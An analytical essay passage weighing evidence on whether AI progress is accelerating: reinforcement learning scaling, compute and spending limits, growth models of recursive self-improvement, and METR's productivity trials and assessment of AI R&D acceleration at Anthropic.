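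Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* A developer can improve a reasoning model by training it more or by letting it write more before it answers. Using OpenAI's data, Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing power per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Increases of that size were possible because spending had started so low. A 10,000-fold increase from DeepSeek-R1's $1 million would cost $10 billion at constant prices, and a second would cost $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

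Ord expects most later gains from this method to come from longer answers. That would shift costs from training, which a developer pays for once, to every use of the model. A developer could still raise benchmark scores with longer answers, but many customers might not pay for the extra computation.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also gives some reason to expect shrinking gains. It fits S-shaped curves to the relation between computing power and performance, based on experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Near the top of such a curve, each tenfold increase in computing power adds less than the one before, so the logarithmic model would be too optimistic. But some of that flattening may come from the test, since no score can exceed 100%.

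Ord's account is also open to doubt. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* concludes that longer answers contributed less to recent progress than many people had believed. If models improved mainly by doing more with an answer of the same length, higher costs per answer are less of an obstacle. To separate the two effects, testers would have to compare old and new models at the same cost per task, but most benchmark results don't hold that cost fixed.

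The boost began as the low base had led at least one researcher to expect. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil expected early in 2025 that progress would accelerate that year, partly because developers could still multiply their spending on reinforcement learning many times over. The predicted end of the boost has not yet appeared. On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI still described the ECI as rising in a straight line, even though both catch-up dates in the illustration had passed.

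Developers may have scaled up reinforcement learning more slowly than the single step from o1 to o3 suggested, in which case the catch-up is still going on. Or the catch-up may have ended on time while something else made up for the loss, such as the faster improvement in OpenAI's base models since February 2026. Scaling up reinforcement learning may also never have mattered as much as switching to it. Developers have published too little about their training for outsiders to tell which explanation is right, and only the first implies that the same slowdown is still ahead.

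Anthropic's recent models are further evidence against explaining changes of pace by computing power alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the models' acceleration since October 2025. This counts against Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had simply used an unusual amount of compute.

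### Limits on further growth

Even if reinforcement learning has room left, the total computing power used for training may not keep growing fivefold a year. Developers achieved that growth by buying more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Runs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold growth becomes 3.6-fold, unless developers buy more chips to make up the difference.

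Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, their computing power can grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

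That total depends on spending and chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. The table combines this estimate with different rates of spending growth and assumes that chips keep the same share of spending. The last column shows the contribution to progress in the logarithmic model, as a percentage of the contribution from fivefold growth.

| Growth in yearly spending | Growth in computing power bought | Contribution to progress |
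|---|---|---|
| 100%, close to JPMorgan's forecast for 2027 | 3.0-fold | 68% |
| 50%, Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 | 2.2-fold | 50% |
| 25%, Entext's forecast for 2027 | 1.9-fold | 39% |
| None, JPMorgan's forecast for 2028 | 1.5-fold | 25% |

Under all of these forecasts, the current pace would slow once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power. But the effect on models would be gradual. Chips bought in one year keep working in the next, so the world's stock of computing power would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

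Spending has grown faster than the money coming in. The four companies in Fitzgerald's table had $209 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after investment, in the year to September 2025, and $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports figures for six companies from Moody's, the credit rating agency. They generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, and Moody's expects them to invest over $800 billion in 2026. They can borrow the difference. Moody's thinks that most of the largest companies can take on more debt, but JPMorgan thinks debt markets are approaching their capacity.

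Some shortages are physical. Moody's reports that suppliers have sold almost all their 2027 and 2028 memory for AI systems, and that connecting to the power grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

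The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans one equal to 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, so a developer who wants fivefold annual growth will have to link several sites or fill a new one with much better chips.

### More experiments and a new constraint

If progress slows because researchers lack new methods, making a single training run larger won't help, but a larger budget can, because it lets them test more ideas at a realistic scale. Suppose each large experiment has a 2% chance of finding a method as useful as reasoning training. Ten experiments would then have an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would have an 87% chance. This is the best argument that higher spending could keep the recent speedup going, because a shortage of new designs is one of the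 likelier explanations for the slowdown on ImageNet.

ImageNet offers only weak support for the idea that more investment speeds up progress, because a record number of entries in 2016 did not prevent progress from slowing. Commercial developers under pressure to release a model every few months may also spend much larger budgets mainly on refining designs that already work.

Today's investment removes a shortage of computing power, but such a shortage played no visible part in how ImageNet's speedup ended. The investment also creates a constraint that barely existed then, because the largest training runs are already too expensive to grow as much as they did. Between 2012 and 2018, the computing power they used could grow 300,000-fold because it started with two GPUs. The same growth from a $1 billion training run would cost $300 trillion at today's prices, or nearly $40 trillion if chips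 kept improving at their current rate over a period of the same length.

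## Whether AI now speeds up AI research

A larger budget lets researchers test more ideas, but somebody still has to think of the ideas and write the code. If AI systems can do part of that work, they could relieve the shortage of new designs that may have slowed progress on ImageNet. Research feedback, the effect of AI systems on how quickly people develop better ones, is therefore directly relevant to how a speedup ends, but it barely existed in 2012–2016.

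### Networks that designed networks

AlexNet could not read research papers, write training code or suggest changes to its own layers, so making it more accurate did not help the engineers working on its successor.

Around 2016, researchers began using neural networks to design other networks. They trained one network by reinforcement learning to propose designs. A program built each design, trained it on photographs and returned its accuracy as the score. This method, called neural architecture search, worked. A later form of it produced PNASNet, the most accurate network on the original photographs in Recht and colleagues' retest. Hernandez and Brown also credit automated search with some of the savings in training computation up to 2019.

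But the search produced networks that were better at recognising photographs, a skill that is useless for designing networks. People also chose the building blocks that the search could combine. A successful search therefore did not make the next one more capable. Large language models are different because they improve at programming from one model to the next, and programming takes up much of an AI researcher's day.

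### A growth model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling $A$ halves the training compute needed for a given result. Let $E$ be research effort. In a common version of the model, software improves at the rate

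$$g=\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Suppose $\lambda=0.6$ and research effort doubles once, perhaps because a new tool makes everyone twice as productive. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5. This gain lasts if $\beta$ is zero, because improvements never get harder to find, but fades if $\beta$ is positive, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. The table shows the growth rate as a multiple of what it would have been without the doubling, for effort that otherwise triples every year.

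| Years after the doubling | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.05 |

With $\beta=0.6$, if a tool gives researchers a one-time boost, the software ends up seven or eight months ahead of where it would have been, but its rate of improvement returns to normal.

The outcome can be very different if AI itself supplies the research effort, because every improvement in the software then adds to the effort. In the simplest case $E=A$, which gives

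$$g=A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth keeps accelerating only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The next table again uses $\lambda=0.6$ and assumes that software efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time.

| Time to double, in months | $\beta=0.4$ | $\beta=0.6$ | $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |

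With $\beta=0.4$, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues call growth to infinity in a finite time an "intelligence explosion". No real quantity can grow to infinity, so the formula must fail at some point, but progress could become extremely fast before then. With $\beta=0.8$, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

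At present people and AI systems share the work. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes AI more helpful, and the extra help eventually brings a further improvement of $x$%. That improvement brings another, and so on, so the total is

$$1+x+x^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-x}$$

as long as $x$ is less than 1. If $x=0.5$, research feedback eventually doubles the rate of software progress, which then settles at the new rate. If $x$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loop can sustain itself.

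The doubling takes time. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both at 0.6 and human effort tripling every year, the rate would be 1.3 times its old value after one year, 1.6 times after two and 1.8 times after three. A loop too weak to sustain itself would therefore still produce several years of acceleration.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of three quantities:

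$$x=\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Software efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates, $g_A/g_R$, is about 1. The last factor, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, measures how much the ECI rises as software improves. Multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so the factor is about 6.5.

That leaves $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. For $x$ to exceed 1, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research more than about 15% more productive.

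Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, no study had clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

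In the formula, 9% per point corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56. At that strength, the rate of software progress could still multiply by 2.3 before settling, so a large acceleration does not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress from threefold to tenfold a year. They add that research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The table applies their formula to other values. The sixfold growth in effort is only an illustration.

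| Software efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 25% |

A gain of 9% per point would already be enough if software improves tenfold a year, but that rate fits the index poorly. Tenfold software progress would add 15 points a year and fivefold growth in training compute another 10, while the record has risen by only about 14 points a year. Threefold software progress with the same compute growth predicts about 18, which is closer.

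The return per point has probably been rising as well. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a 16-point average may understate the return on the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

The speedup could also weaken if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each take half of the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total computation falls from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency almost doubles, but further work on that step can never raise the gain past a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Progress would then slow for much the same reason it does after a one-time change of method.

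Experiments are another possible constraint. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for results, faster coding may help only a little. Some new methods also help only in larger training runs, so using AI to speed up research could not fully replace growth in computing power.

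Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled amateur forecasters 8%, that effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### From a slowdown to an unreliable trial

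The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is to let people use it on some tasks and not on others. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, choosing at random which tasks allowed AI. The programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The trial had only 16 participants, who used early-2025 tools on software projects rather than AI research. Still, they misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust later surveys in which staff estimate their own gains.

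METR began a follow-up in August 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks. The trial broke down because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others kept certain tasks out of the study. One developer told METR (2026) that working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

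Developers bias the trial's result downwards when they withhold tasks on which AI would help. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the trial will show no effect.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models make developers materially faster and that the true gain is probably larger than it appears in the raw data. Posts online gave the speedup as 18%, but Bowley points out that METR considered the data too compromised to support a reliable figure. METR plans to run shorter experiments with higher pay and to study records of how people use AI in ordinary work. By early 2026, AI had probably gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up, but the best method of measuring the effect no longer gave reliable results.

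### What eight times as much code implies

Surveys don't require finding people who will work without AI. Technical workers who answered METR's survey in 2026 reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

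Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its staff were merging (adding to the company's shared code) about eight times as much finished code per day as in 2021–2024. This figure comes from code records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

Code is only part of research, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the progress. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original study of time horizons, tried several standard economic models and found that all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. For illustration, suppose that research output is

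$$\text{output}=\text{code}^{0.4}\times\text{other work}^{0.6}$$

If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work is unchanged, output then rises by a factor of $8^{0.4}$, or 2.3. This assumes each line is worth as much as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of only 1.7.

Kwa assumed equal quality and length, and said the estimate was his own opinion, which others at METR disagreed with. His estimate is better evidence than a poll because it starts from something Anthropic can count. But the company had no comparison group, so other changes, such as better internal tools or different rules for merging code, could have contributed.

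Anthropic's June report also compared how well Claude and human researchers choose what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If the comparison was fair, AI's help is no longer limited to writing code that people have already planned, which would make that help more relevant to a shortage of new ideas.

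### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is a study METR published on 5 November 2026, after working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and software efficiency, staff numbers, code records and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express reports that the data covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

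On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR's finding that the company had made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in the benchmark trend. METR judged overall that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of those who worked on the study accepted the estimate, though some disagreed.

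Estimates of the speedup depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about this estimate, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts at about 80%. On those numbers, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of 1.9 times. If the true acceleration was only 1.3 times, AI would have increased the pace by about a quarter.

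Doubling the pace of progress requires a large increase in research effort if computing power keeps growing at the same rate. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so software normally accounts for about 40% of progress on a logarithmic scale. It uses the growth model with $\lambda=0.6$ and shows the immediate effect of extra effort, before any fading.

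| Increase in research effort | Software progress speeds up by | Overall progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4-fold | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 7-fold | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 12-fold | 4.4 times | 2.4 times |

In this illustration, the twofold gain that Kwa treats as a minimum would speed up overall progress by only a fifth. An acceleration of 1.9 times would need seven times the effort and would make software 34 times as efficient each year, instead of three times. METR's researchers were surprised. They explain in their summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that they had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent a marked acceleration unless other inputs grew remarkably.

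In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because gains in individual productivity don't necessarily speed up the company's progress by the same amount. Interviews suggested that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was making few contributions entirely on its own.

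Even if the polls were accurate, they would not show that the loop sustains itself. A doubling in productivity reaches the threshold of 15% per point only if the newer model is less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of the older one. Anthropic's best public scores rose at a rate of 23 points a year from November 2025 to June 2026. If its models kept gaining at that rate and the polls were four months apart, the difference would be nearly 8 points, and the return would again be about 9% per point.

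### Evidence the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that matters most here, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

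In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

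An earlier Anthropic risk report shows why outside access is useful. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

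The difference between "less than two" and 1.97 is small, but it matters because Anthropic had tied a safety threshold to the pace of research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

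Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But its safety commitments also give it reasons to report a lower number. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's finding deserves more weight than Anthropic's claims, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

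### How far the finding extends

AI's help with AI research almost certainly did not cause the speedup of 2024. The best estimate of when that speedup began is April 2024, and a year later METR's trial still found that AI tools slowed programmers down. METR's study of Anthropic concerns a later change, since it compares the company's present pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, nearly all of which falls after the speedup began. AI's help can therefore keep progress fast or accelerate it again, but something else, probably the new use of reinforcement learning, started the speedup.

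AI's help with research may not fully explain Anthropic's later acceleration either. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low starting rate makes a return to normal look like a speedup. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than its measured rate in those years, an acceleration of 1.9 times would be about 1.6 times. This explanation fits the public record of Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

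Mythos could also have been mostly a one-time jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos's gain on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 87 hours. A reader replied that the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, stayed on the earlier trend, so Mythos had not made the smaller models improve faster. The internal models that METR saw are evidence against a single jump, because the faster trend continues after Mythos when they are included. But outsiders cannot run their own tests on those unreleased models.

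The acceleration also applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's index, like the ECI, favours work that a computer can check, and METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the speedup. But METR also thinks that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects, and that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Narrow skills might be enough to sustain a loop in which AI improves AI software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help improve AI software from the broader ones that matter to the economy. If AI becomes very good at making training more efficient, that work could accelerate while progress in messier fields stays slow. But a loop that optimises existing methods may never produce a new one. The ImageNet record suggests that new methods matter, because refining old designs brought smaller yearly gains than the new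 designs of 2014 and 2015 did.

The strongest reason for caution is that one company may not represent the whole field. The public ECI was still rising in a straight line in early November. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records also shows no sign of continuing acceleration. Those records cover only four months, but they come from real research, where strong feedback should be visible.

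Some of this conflict could come from timing, because the public index leaves out unreleased models. Later releases should show whether it does. If scores across the whole frontier began to rise twice as fast as their recent 14 points a year, new releases would be about 7 points above the old line after six months. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April, so a gap of 7 would be hard to mistake for normal scatter. If Anthropic alone has sped up, its new models should still score increasingly far above the line once it releases them. If they do not, either its gains on its internal index do not carry over to other tests or the company was mainly catching up.

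Progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It also mentions signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates have increased further in recent months. A loop strength of about 0.5 and a self-sustaining loop would both produce such signs at first. To tell them apart, we would need to know how much research effort each new model adds, which Anthropic has not published.
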